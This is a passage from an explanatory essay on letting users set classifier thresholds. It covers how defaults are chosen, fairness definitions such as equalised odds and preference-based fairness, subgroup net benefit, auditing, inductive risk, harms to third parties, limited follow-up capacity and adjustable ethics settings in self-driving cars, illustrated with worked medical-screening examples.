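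Logging changes to the cut-off would let others find out what happened, though it wouldn't make anyone choose better. A useful log would record who made each change, when, from what value and under which version of the model. Amazon Web Services already links each collection of faces in Rekognition to a numbered version of its face model. With a similar record, Ana's clinic could see that she chose 10% under the old scores and ask whether the setting still suits her.

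The best way to measure a default's influence is to randomly assign new users different defaults and compare the settings they end up with. If half start at 8% and half at 12%, any lasting difference between the groups is due to the default. Detecting an effect as large as the average 27 points would take about 50 users per group, while detecting a five-point effect would take roughly 1,600 per group. (These figures assume a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level.) In medicine, doctors would have to consider both defaults acceptable, which rules out testing the most worrying settings on patients.

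### Choosing a default

A system has to do something when a user skips the question, so some default is unavoidable. Providers may cite this to reject accusations of steering, but they still choose the value and can explain how they chose it.

One way to choose a default is to survey users and take the median threshold. Another is to take the threshold with the least expected loss. Suppose five patients have thresholds of 4%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 40%, with the same total harm and evenly spread scores as in the earlier calculations. The median is 10%, but the threshold with the least expected loss is the mean, 16%, because the patient at 40% loses so much from a low threshold.

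| Default | Average squared distance, all five | Average squared distance without the patient at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (median) | 210 | 38 |
| 16% (mean) | 174 | 74 |

For all five patients, a default set at the median leads to about a fifth more loss from errors than one set at the mean. But the patient with a threshold of 40% has the strongest reason to change the setting herself. If she does, the default only has to suit the other four, whose mean is 10%, and the median becomes the better choice. A default should therefore suit the people who will keep it, some of whom will do so because they don't understand it rather than because they are happy with it.

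Bad answers also distort the median less than the mean. If the patient at 40% misreads the question and says 90%, the mean rises to 26% but the median stays at 10%.

Professional guidance is available before anyone has run a survey, and can take account of treatment effects that patients may not know about. It also makes someone accountable for the number. But guidelines reflect professionals' values as well as their knowledge. In the bowel cancer study by Boone and colleagues, patients would typically accept over three times as many false alarms per extra cancer detected as professionals would. Guidelines can also conflict, as they do on tamoxifen.

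A sensible provider would probably use guidance to rule out medically indefensible settings, then choose a default from the rest based on the thresholds patients report. If those reports are few or noisy, the median threshold is safer. Once an audit shows who keeps the default, the provider can estimate which setting gives those people the lowest expected loss and adjust the default accordingly.

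## What happens to fairness when people choose different thresholds?

Even with a good default, two groups of users may choose different settings. The test will then miss more ill people in one group and raise more false alarms in the other, even though the model works equally well for both.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people take the test in the running example. Each group has 100 ill people and the same spread of scores, but their members choose different thresholds.

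| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the 10% cut-off | 70% | 30% |
| Choose the 30% cut-off | 30% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 18.2% | 12.9% |
| Ill people missed | 16 | 24 |
| False alarms | 164 | 116 |

Group 1's sensitivity is the weighted average of the sensitivities at the two cut-offs, 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%. This assumes that people's choices are unrelated to their scores or to whether they are ill. But people with worrying symptoms may prefer a low cut-off. If half of the ill people in group 2 chose the 10% cut-off, the group's sensitivity would be 80% instead of 76%.

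The test misses half as many again in group 2 as in group 1. Whether that is unfair depends on what fairness requires.

### Why personal settings breach equalised odds

One widely used definition comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if, among people with the same true outcome, its decisions don't depend on which group they belong to. For a medical test, this means two conditions:

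P(flagged | ill, group 1) = P(flagged | ill, group 2)

P(flagged | well, group 1) = P(flagged | well, group 2)

In other words, both groups must have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. The example fails on both counts.

Hardt and colleagues point out that if a score satisfies equalised odds, so does any single cut-off applied to it, meaning that the cut-off has the same error rates in both groups. But when people choose their own cut-offs, the decision depends on their choice as well as the score. If that choice is related to group membership, the error rates will usually differ between groups.

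The clinic could restore equalised odds by overriding some people's choices. If it moved 400 people in group 1 from the 10% threshold to the 30% threshold, both groups would have a sensitivity of 76%. It would miss eight more ill people in group 1 and find no more in group 2, which critics call levelling down. If it instead moved 400 people in group 2 from 30% to 10%, it would find eight more ill people there but cause 48 more false alarms among people who had asked for fewer.

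### Fairness based on preferences

On another view, equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone: act when a person's calibrated risk is above that person's own threshold. Suppose everyone who chooses a 10% threshold has Ana's utilities and everyone who chooses 30% has Ruth's. The table shows the test's average value to each group, in points of utility.

| Setting | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal error rates? |
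|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 2.18 | 1.02 | Yes |
| 30% for everyone | 2.30 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Personal | 2.51 | 1.79 | No |

Both groups do best with personal settings, even though these are the only ones that produce unequal error rates.

*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) proposes two definitions of fairness that allow such differences. A classifier offers "preferred impact" if every group benefits at least as much from it as from a classifier that benefits all groups equally. It offers "preferred treatment" if no group would benefit more from another group's rule.

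The preferred-treatment criterion measures benefit as the share of a group that receives a desirable outcome, such as a loan. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) notes that this assumes one outcome is desirable and the other is not. That is reasonable for loans but not for medical tests. The medical test flags 24.8% of group 1 and 19.2% of group 2. If being flagged is the benefit, group 2 would prefer group 1's settings, and if not being flagged is the benefit, group 1 would prefer group 2's. Personal settings therefore fail the criterion either way.

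They pass if benefit is measured as utility. Group 1 gets 2.51 points from its own choices, but would get only 2.26 if the clinic assigned its members settings at random in group 2's proportions. For group 2, the figures are 1.79 and 1.22.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a group's preference can still conflict with that of some of its members, and they leave this problem to later work. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) defines fairness for individuals instead. It starts from an earlier principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar outcomes. In the paper's example, three equally qualified students at a careers fair each want to meet a different employer. The principle would require giving all three similar chances of meeting each employer, which rules out sending each student to their first choice.

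Their definition compares each person with every other person. In each comparison, the person's outcome must either be similar enough to the other's or be one they like at least as much as some alternative that would have been similar enough. Giving every student their first choice satisfies the definition, as does any arrangement in which nobody would rather have someone else's outcome.

If everyone chooses from the same menu of cut-offs, personal cut-offs are fair in the sense that no one has reason to envy another person's setting, because they could have picked it themselves. They may still envy another person's result, as an ill person whom the test missed may well envy one whose illness it detected.

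But passing this test does not guarantee that people do well. Kim and colleagues construct a case that counts as fair even though everyone gets a utility of zero, when assigning everyone the same outcome would have given each person a utility of one. A provider could similarly offer everyone the same menu of bad settings. Kim and colleagues suggest also requiring a minimum level of welfare. Their method also assumes that the decision-maker knows people's preferences, which is hard to achieve when people's answers are as noisy as they are in surveys about cancer screening.

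### What equal error rates can cost

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when developers train a model to equalise error rates. They used US insurance records to build models that predict a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The researchers calculated net benefit at two thresholds from clinical guidelines, 7.5% and 20%, and assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by 27.5%.

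With ordinary training, sensitivity and the false positive rate at a given cut-off were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with each group's rate of heart attacks and strokes. A shared cut-off can therefore violate equalised odds too, because groups with different disease rates usually have different score distributions.

The researchers then added a penalty for breaching equalised odds and gradually increased it. A strong penalty brought the error rates together but lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from poor calibration, as the scores bunched around the average, overstating low risks and understating high ones. Adjusting the cut-offs to correct for this recovered most of the net benefit, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as under ordinary training. A mild penalty did little harm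 and sometimes improved calibration.

They also tried training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in overall performance, and optimising performance for the worst-served group. After they adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. They recommend building a model that is well calibrated for every group, then choosing thresholds based on patients' preferences and the effects of treatment.

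The study supports personal settings only indirectly, because it used the same two thresholds for everyone and assumed that the harms and benefits of treatment were the same in every group. Pfohl and colleagues think the analysis could be extended to individual preferences, but they did not test this.

### Comparing benefits between groups

Ordinary net benefit is a poor way to compare groups. A policy of treating no one has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it leaves a group with more disease worse off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the burden of disease to the formula:

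subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the harm from untreated illness that treatment removes. It is 45/70, or 0.64, for Ana and 35/70, or 0.5, for Ruth. A group with no illness scores 1, and a group in which everyone is ill and untreated scores 0.

The researchers tested the measure on data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. They built models to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, and assumed that everyone with a risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise programme that cuts the risk by 58%. The table shows the net benefit for each subgroup per 10,000 people.

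| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one joins the programme | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model that includes ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity underestimated risk in the minority groups, so the Asian group lost 32 of its 55 points. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. An auditor should therefore look at how much each group benefits as well as the gap between groups.

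Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that groups' interests conflict when resources are limited. In a second example, lung cancer screening, they capped scans at 3% of people and compared ways of setting the cut-offs. Choosing among the best options changed the overall benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000 people, but changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2. Favouring the most deprived people would therefore have reduced the overall benefit very little.

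Adding up net benefit across groups raises another problem, because a true positive may be worth more to one group than to another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, illustrate this with SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk. Compared with treating everyone, using SCORE2 at a threshold of 3% had a net benefit 0.00160 lower for men but 0.00345 higher for women. With equal numbers of men and women, SCORE2 has the higher average net benefit.

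That conclusion reverses if a true positive is worth more than about 2.16 times (0.00345/0.00160) as much to men as to women. Clinical trials suggest that the treatment lowers risk by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87, so the conclusion holds. If the reduction in women were 12%, the ratio would be 2.33 and treating everyone would be better. The researchers deliberately picked a threshold at which men and women differ, and they suspect poor calibration explains the result for men.

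Wang and colleagues also show that if a policy benefits every group, no difference in the value of a true positive can reverse the overall result. In the running example, both groups do better with personal settings than with either shared setting, so the case for personal settings does not depend on how much weight each group gets.

### When the same setting means different tradeoffs

All of this assumes that a score of 10% means the same thing in both groups. Suppose instead that the scores are accurate in group 1 but show only half the true odds of illness in group 2. A score of 10% in group 2 then means a risk of 18%.

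Two women, one from each group, would both accept nine false alarms to avoid one missed case, so both choose a 10% threshold. The woman in group 1 gets the tradeoff she wants, but the woman in group 2 gets a setting meant for someone who would accept only 4.5 false alarms. She would have to choose about 5% to get the same tradeoff. Both women see 10% on the screen, so neither can notice the difference.

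*Designing equitable algorithms* describes a similar problem in a diabetes model that leaves out race and ethnicity. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test expected to benefit them, while about 9% of white patients would get a test expected to do them more harm than good. The paper treats calibration as a principle of fairness in its own right.

Adding ethnicity to a model can correct such errors, but some researchers object that this treats race as a biological fact or builds in existing biases. There may also be too little data for some groups. Asian people made up 2.1% of the diabetes sample and Black people 1.6%, and a hospital's own records may include only a few people from some groups. Personal settings make this harder because the scores have to be accurate for every group across the whole range of cut-offs.

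### When is a chosen difference unjust?

Even if the scores are equally accurate in both groups, whether group 2's lower sensitivity is unjust depends on why its members chose higher cut-offs.

Some people may choose different thresholds because their values differ. Ruth minds the operation more than Ana does, and if she understands the risks and would give the same answer next month, her setting doesn't seem unjust. Moving her cut-off to 10% would lower the test's value to her from 1.25 points to 0.15. This justifies following Ruth's choice, but not giving everyone in group 2 a higher default, since 30% of the group chose the lower cut-off.

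Others may choose a high threshold because they can't afford the care that follows a flag. Suppose Ana has to pay for the operation herself, and the bill lowers the value of both outcomes with the operation by 10 points. The harm of a needless operation rises from 5 to 15 and the benefit of a necessary one falls from 45 to 35, so her threshold rises from 10% to 30%. Her utilities are now the same as Ruth's, so a system that records only thresholds, or even the utilities behind them, can't distinguish the two women.

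Overriding Ana's choice would not help her, because at the 10% cut-off she would get more false alarms and more bills, and the test would be worth only 0.15 points to her. If someone else paid for the operation, she would choose 10% again and the test would be worth 3.05 points. The injustice lies in the cost of care, so the remedy is to reduce it. If 400 of the 700 people in group 2 who chose 30% did so because of cost, covering the cost would give the two groups the same mix of settings, and the test would find eight more ill people in group 2.

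Poor information, by contrast, can lead people to choose a setting that doesn't fit their own values. Suppose Ana can afford the operation but wrongly believes that recovery would be as hard for her as for Ruth. She chooses 30% and loses 0.30 points by her own values. A good explanation could fix this, since information can change what people want, as it did in the trial by Hersch and colleagues. But if the clinic offers its explanation in only one language, people who don't read that language well may be more likely to choose the wrong setting.

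Past mistreatment is harder to deal with. A patient may choose a high cut-off because staff ignored her pain after an earlier operation. If that is likely to happen again, a needless operation really would be worse for her than for other people, so the hospital should not treat her threshold as a misunderstanding. It should respect her setting and improve its care. If its care has already improved, she is still entitled to ask for evidence before changing her mind.

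Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 study that fairness methods generally don't account for how structural racism and economic inequality produce differences in health. Personal thresholds don't solve this, because a threshold reflects a person's circumstances as well as their values, and it's impossible to tell from the threshold alone which one led to it.

### Who uses the control?

Groups with the same preferences can also end up with different error rates because one uses the control less. Suppose half of each group has preferences like Ana's and half like Ruth's, and the default is 10%. Among the people like Ruth, 60% of those in group 1 change the setting, but only 10% of those in group 2 do.

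| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People at the 30% cut-off | 30% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Average value of the test, in points | 1.93 | 1.66 |

The test is worth less to group 2, because many of its members get false alarms they would have chosen to avoid. Counting only missed cases would make the test seem to serve group 2 better.

A better default would help more than urging people to use the control. If the default were 30%, and people like Ana changed it at the same rates, the test would be worth 2.09 points to group 1 and 2.02 to group 2. Both groups would gain, and the gap between them would shrink by almost three-quarters.

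There is little direct evidence on who changes such settings. The user count for Jigsaw's comment filter, Tune, doesn't break users down by age, education or language. Kumar and colleagues found that the best cut-off for toxic comments varied somewhat with age, but their finding is about what people want from a filter, not whether they would adjust one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that uptake could be unequal. Many people dropped out of Fusiak and colleagues' survey of elicitation methods, and most of those who finished had a degree. If people with less education were more likely to drop out, a clinic that used a similar questionnaire would know less about their preferences. But we can't confirm this without knowing who dropped out. Language can also limit how well a control works, since Tune's dial worked properly only for comments in English.

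### What can an auditor measure?

An auditor could begin by comparing the groups' error rates at each fixed setting. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* did this at a single risk threshold of 5%, and also checked calibration and ranking. With personal settings, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison at every setting people use. In the two-group example, the groups would have identical error rates at each cut-off, so the auditor would correctly clear the model but would not see that the test misses more ill people in group 2.

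Different error rates at a fixed setting don't prove that the model is at fault either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups when the groups' health differs. Suppose a third group has 75 people per 1,000 with scores of 30% or more, instead of 150, and 75 more with scores below 10%. People in each score range have the same risk as before. The sensitivity of the 10% cut-off is then 83% instead of 90%, because a larger share of the ill people in this group have low scores.

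Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the data so that the groups are alike in relevant ways before comparing them. This requires assumptions about why the groups differ. If the data leave out certain people, the comparison can be wrong with or without reweighting.

By comparing the distribution of settings in each group, an auditor could see whether the groups choose different settings and whether they change the default at different rates, especially if the auditor also knew who had kept the default. The comparison would not explain those differences. The distributions could also match even when the same setting produces different error tradeoffs in the two groups, so the auditor would need to check each group's calibration near the settings its members use.

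Net benefit at each person's own threshold comes closest to measuring whether the test serves people as they want. To calculate it, the auditor has to measure that threshold separately from the saved setting. Someone like Ruth, who never changed the 10% default, gets a net benefit of 0.004 at her own threshold. An auditor who took her setting as her threshold would record 0.068 and conclude that the test served her very well. Even with a correctly measured threshold, the auditor could not tell whether the person chose it because of cost or bad information.

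Personal settings can also distort auditors' data. If people with high cut-offs have fewer follow-up scans, doctors will find fewer of their illnesses, and some missed cases will count as true negatives. The test's sensitivity for Group 2 would then look better than it is. To avoid this, the auditor would have to follow up a sample of people whom the test did not flag.

An audit would need about 390 ill people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 84% and 76% at the usual 5% significance level. At a prevalence of 10%, that means testing about 3,900 people per group. Splitting the groups further by age, language or setting would increase the total.

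None of these measurements would distinguish Ruth from the version of Ana who can't afford the operation. To tell them apart, the auditor could ask people with high cut-offs what they would choose if follow-up care were free. If a clinic started paying for that care, the change in people's settings would be better evidence than their answers to a hypothetical question.

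## When should the choice belong to the user, and when should it be limited?

Even if a clinic gives Ana and Ruth well-made controls and a good default, it must still decide whether the choice should be theirs. The usual argument for letting users choose starts from an older debate about whether scientists can avoid moral judgements in their work. The argument is strongest when the user bears the consequences of both kinds of error, and it weakens as more of the harm falls on other people.

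### Every cut-off contains a value judgement

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require far more evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

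Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares hospitals with courts. Emergency departments accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while the justice system lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

A developer who fixes a cancer test's threshold at 30% makes the same kind of judgement. At that threshold, one missed case counts as much as 2.3 needless operations, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it. Ana's own figure is nine, but her result is based on the developer's.

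The developer could try to avoid the value judgement by reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner's critics proposed the same approach for scientists. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which takes another judgement. Douglas agrees that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgement to an earlier step.

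For classifiers, this reply is only partly convincing. A developer who displays "15%" has decided that the model is accurate enough to show to patients. But Ana and Ruth can act differently on a score of 15%, which they can't do if they see only the absence of a flag. Other philosophers have also criticized Rudner's reasoning. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of their criticism but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

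Douglas gives a more troubling example, about the data themselves. In a 1978 study, researchers exposed rats to dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. A pathologist who calls the doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them healthy.

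People who label training data face the same choice between errors. If they label every doubtful tumour as malignant, the model's scores will reflect their caution, and a user can't remove it by moving the cut-off. Showing users the probability therefore lets them make only one of the value judgements, while the developer still makes others.

The argument from inductive risk also shows only that somebody's values must set the cut-off. We need a further premise to conclude that those values should be Ana's, for example that the person who bears the consequences of the errors has the best claim to weigh them.

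### Six ways to use the score

Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski defended that premise for medicine in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They argued that no single threshold can be right for all patients, because patients differ in their values and attitudes to risk. They used breast screening as their example and compared six "pathways" from a scan to a biopsy decision.

| Pathway | What the AI system does | Does anyone use the patient's values? | Who has the final say? |
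|---|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the probability of cancer | Yes, the clinician | Clinician |
| B | Makes a recommendation tailored to the patient | Yes, the AI system | Clinician |
| C | Estimates the probability of cancer | No | Clinician |
| D | Makes a recommendation from a fixed threshold | No | Clinician |
| E | Decides from a fixed threshold | No | AI system |
| F | Makes a decision tailored to the patient | Yes, the AI system | AI system |

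Birch and his co-authors favour A and B, in which the patient fills in the finance-style questionnaire about risk. In A, the doctor combines the answers with the AI's probability, while in B the software combines them and the doctor can reject the result. They object to C, D and E because these options ignore the patient's values. Their main objection to F is that patients don't currently trust a system without a human reader, so it would disappear if patients came to trust such systems.

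C shows that displaying a probability isn't enough. A doctor who sees 15% and knows nothing about the patient's preferences will probably apply their own threshold.

The four researchers surveyed American patient advocacy groups to find out what patients wanted. Most respondents accepted some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a reader or an algorithm would hide the uncertainty in their scan, or handle it without accounting for their values. According to Stanford HAI, patient groups at Stanford and Washington University both rejected approaches that left the doctor out.

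The survey is modest evidence, because Washington University describes it as small and gives no percentages, and members of advocacy groups may hold firmer views about their care than most patients do. It also supports consulting patients more clearly than it supports letting them set the threshold, since a patient can resent a doctor who ignores her values without wanting that control herself.

Birch and his co-authors concede that the wording of their questionnaire, or misunderstanding of it, could distort the answers. They also concede that clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use a patient's profile, which is harder than following a flag.

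They also warn that a single probability can look too precise if the training data were few or unrepresentative, and suggest showing a range instead. But a range of 8% to 14% doesn't tell Ana what to do when her threshold is 10%. The formula for the threshold requires one best estimate, so a display that shows a range should also show the best estimate.

### Advice and decisions

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) makes a similar case about treatment. Its example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. But a patient with a terminal illness may prefer comfort to a longer life. A doctor could discuss the ranking with the patient, but McDougall objects that the patient's values would then be considered only in response to someone else's ranking. McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's priorities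 shape the ranking from the start.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci replies that this argument confuses AI with machine learning, overlooks how large datasets could help to personalise treatment, and fails to distinguish advice from decisions. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later returned to the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*.

More data might well improve the estimate of Ana's risk, but it would not show how much she minds a needless operation. A better objection is that advice is different from a decision. A patient can refuse every treatment on a ranked list or the biopsy that follows a flag.

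A classifier often gives advice only when it flags someone. If the cut-off is 30% and Ana scores 20%, nobody calls her, and she has no advice to accept or refuse. The system has in effect made the decision for people below the cut-off.

### Why not decide case by case?

One way to avoid this is to show everyone their probability and let them decide. Jha thinks patients want this. It also removes the need to elicit or store a threshold, and Ana can consider things that no questionnaire covered, such as a new job or a sick parent.

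Giving people a score for each case and letting them decide works badly when there are many cases. A reader can't consider a toxicity score for each of several thousand comments, and would have to read much of the abuse to judge it. If a screening programme explained a probability to each of 1,000 people, its staff would spend most of their time on people whose results were clear.

The clinic could instead consult only the people for whom the choice matters. If all its patients have thresholds between 10% and 30%, it can reassure the 710 who score below 10% and offer follow-up to the 150 who score 30% or more. It then needs to ask only the other 140 what they want. This keeps most of the benefit of deciding case by case, as long as the clinic has estimated that range correctly.

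Someone still has to explain the options, and a professional knows what the operation involves and may notice that a patient has misread the question. But professionals have values of their own, and in the bowel cancer study they accepted far fewer false alarms than patients did. A doctor could limit the influence of their own values by recording the patient's preferences before either of them sees the score.

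Other parties may want to adjust the system too. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency, for whom growth hormone might add about two centimetres. The boy might think that worth two years of daily injections, but his doctor, the insurer and the drug company could each take a different view. Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-4, a language model, to consider the case as the doctor, the insurer and the parents. An insurer could use the same flexibility that McDougall wants for patients, so a value-flexible system needs a rule about who may set its values.

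### The burden of choosing

Some people don't want to choose, like the sleep scorers who opposed a slider. A patient may find the choice distressing, especially if she expects to blame herself for a missed cancer. It is best to make the choice optional. A patient who asks her doctor to decide has still exercised control, and her reluctance doesn't justify withholding it from others.

Regret is harder to avoid. Of the 140 people who score between 10% and 30%, 20 are ill. If all 140 chose a 30% cut-off, those 20 would eventually learn that they missed follow-up because of the setting they chose. Ruth, if she were one of them, could reasonably accept responsibility, as she might after hearing the risks and refusing an operation. Her choice was good by her own values, even though it turned out badly.

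A patient who chooses to get follow-up only when a test puts her risk at 30% or higher is responsible only for that choice. If the test showed 20% when it should have shown 35%, she would have wanted follow-up at the correct score, so the developer or the clinic should be held responsible for the miss. The same applies if the clinic never explained what 30% meant. Otherwise, a company could add a threshold setting mainly to shift blame onto its customers.

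Yu and colleagues note that legal scholars are still examining what happens legally when a doctor overrides an AI recommendation out of respect for a patient's values. Until courts or legislators settle this, a cautious doctor may prefer the default even if the patient wants something else.

### When errors fall on other people

Ana's threshold, H/(H + B), counts only the harm and benefit to her. If the errors also affect other people, their losses belong in the formula:

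t = (H + Hₒ) / (H + Hₒ + B + Bₒ)

Here Hₒ is the harm that a false alarm does to others, and Bₒ is the harm to others that acting on a real case prevents. (The extension, like the figures below, is this reference's own.)

If a disease is contagious and each missed case does 45 points of harm to the people it infects, Ana's threshold falls from 10% to about 5% and Ruth's from 30% to about 16%. Their thresholds still differ, which is a reason to give them different settings. But Ruth can't claim a right to 30%, because her missed cases also harm people who never agreed to it.

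With comment filters, the errors that affect others are false alarms, which hide people's harmless comments. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) note that toxicity models wrongly flag a lot of African American English, mock insults among queer people, and words that simply name an identity. Suppose a reader assigns 1 point to losing a harmless comment and 4 points to avoiding an abusive one. Her filter should then hide comments that are more than 20% likely to be abusive. If the loss to the speaker counts for another point, that threshold rises to 33%.

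Whether the speaker's interest in being heard should count depends on who applies the filter. Nobody owes a stranger their attention, so a reader who hides too much in her own feed does the speaker little wrong. A platform that removes a comment for everyone takes away the speaker's whole audience for it, and may suspend the account as well. This is a reason to prefer many personal filters to one strict shared filter, though a speaker could still lose most of their audience if enough readers chose strict settings.

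In police face searches, suppose a false match wastes 1 point of an officer's time, and finding the right person is worth 49. An officer who counts only these effects should follow up any match with at least a 2% chance of being right. If a false match also does 50 points of harm to the person it picks out, the threshold rises to 51%. (These are probabilities, not the software's similarity scores.)

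Letting the affected person choose wouldn't work either, since a guilty suspect would always pick a setting that returned no matches. When the two sides want opposite things and neither can withdraw, a public rule should determine the setting. The British government plans to create an independent body that could write such a rule.

### When follow-up places run out

A patient's choice can affect other people even if her disease isn't contagious. Suppose the clinic has 200 follow-up places for every 1,000 people it tests. At a cut-off of 30%, it flags 150 people and has 50 places to spare. If everyone chooses a 10% cut-off, it flags 290, and 90 of them can't have the follow-up they asked for.

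In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) use "realised net benefit" to mean the benefit a hospital can achieve within its limits. They show in four case studies how a fixed limit, such as three free intensive care beds, reduces the benefit of a model that helps decide whom to admit. The table applies this idea to the running example, assuming that all 1,000 people have Ana's utilities.

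| Cut-off | How the clinic fills its places | Ill people followed up | False alarms followed up | Average value, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone flagged | 70 | 80 | 2.75 |
| 10% | Everyone flagged (needs 290 places) | 90 | 200 | 3.05 |
| 10% | 200 places, in random order | 62 | 138 | 2.10 |
| 10% | 200 places, highest scores first | At least 77 | At most 123 | At least 2.86 |

If the clinic fills its places in random order, it finds eight fewer ill people with the lower cut-off than with the higher one, because low-risk people take places from high-risk people.

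The patients can't avoid this by choosing sensibly, because each does better with 10% whatever the others choose. If everyone else uses 30%, there are free places, so Ana can switch to 10% and get 3.05 points from the test instead of 2.75. If everyone else uses 10%, she gets 2.10 points by doing the same and only 1.90 by choosing 30%. They therefore all choose 10% and get 2.10 points each, although they would each get 2.75 if they all used 30%.

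Ruth is also worse off because of Ana's choice. If half the patients are like Ana and half are like Ruth, and they all choose their own best cut-off, the clinic flags 220 people. Filling the places in random order gives Ana 2.77 points and Ruth 1.14, an average of 1.95. A shared cut-off of 30% would have given them an average of 2.00, so the gain from personal settings is lost.

Ranking flagged people by score fixes most of this. In the mixed group, the 20 people who miss out would then all be patients like Ana with scores below 30%. Ruth would keep her 1.25 points and the average would be at least 2.1, so personal settings would again do better than the shared one.

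The clinic should rank people by risk, not by how much they say they would gain. If choosing a low threshold moved patients up the queue, they would have a reason to understate how much they mind an operation.

The score also helps when there are places to spare. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) compares clinical models with random selection at a given capacity, and assumes that any places left after everyone flagged has been treated are filled at random. At the 30% cut-off, filling the clinic's 50 spare places at random would find about two more ill people, while giving them to the people with the next-highest scores would find at least seven.

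Some limits are flexible. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, which recovers part of the lost benefit but makes each false positive worse. A clinic that could buy extra scans would face a similar tradeoff.

The cost of a place can also go into a patient's threshold. A follow-up uses up a place whether or not the person is ill, so if that place would have been worth K points to someone else, the threshold becomes

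t = (H + K) / (H + B)

With K at 2.5 points, Ana's threshold rises from 10% to 15% and Ruth's from 30% to 35%. Each still gets a personal setting, now adjusted for the queue.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

The clinic's problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each person chooses what is best for themselves. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used this idea to argue that drivers should not choose how a self-driving car behaves when it can't avoid hurting someone. Each passenger is safer in a car that protects its passengers first, but if everyone chooses such a car, the roads become more dangerous for all. They therefore want one compulsory setting that minimises the risk of harm to everyone.

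*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores the opposite policy. The knob gives the passenger's life a weight x, from 0 to 1, and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the course with the lower result. With x at 0.6, a passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, the result is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%, the result for going straight falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight.

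Such a control needs a limit. At an extreme setting, where a passenger values their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues think each legal system should decide how much selfishness to allow. They also think selfish settings should bring higher insurance premiums, and manufacturers that allow illegal settings should share the liability. The point about liability comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin, who opposed adjustable settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014).

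Contissa and colleagues also give a reason not to impose one setting on everyone. In surveys from 2015, most people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. If the law required self-driving cars to minimise deaths, many people might refuse to use them, and the public would lose whatever safety the cars bring. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that there should be no ethics settings, whether personal or compulsory.

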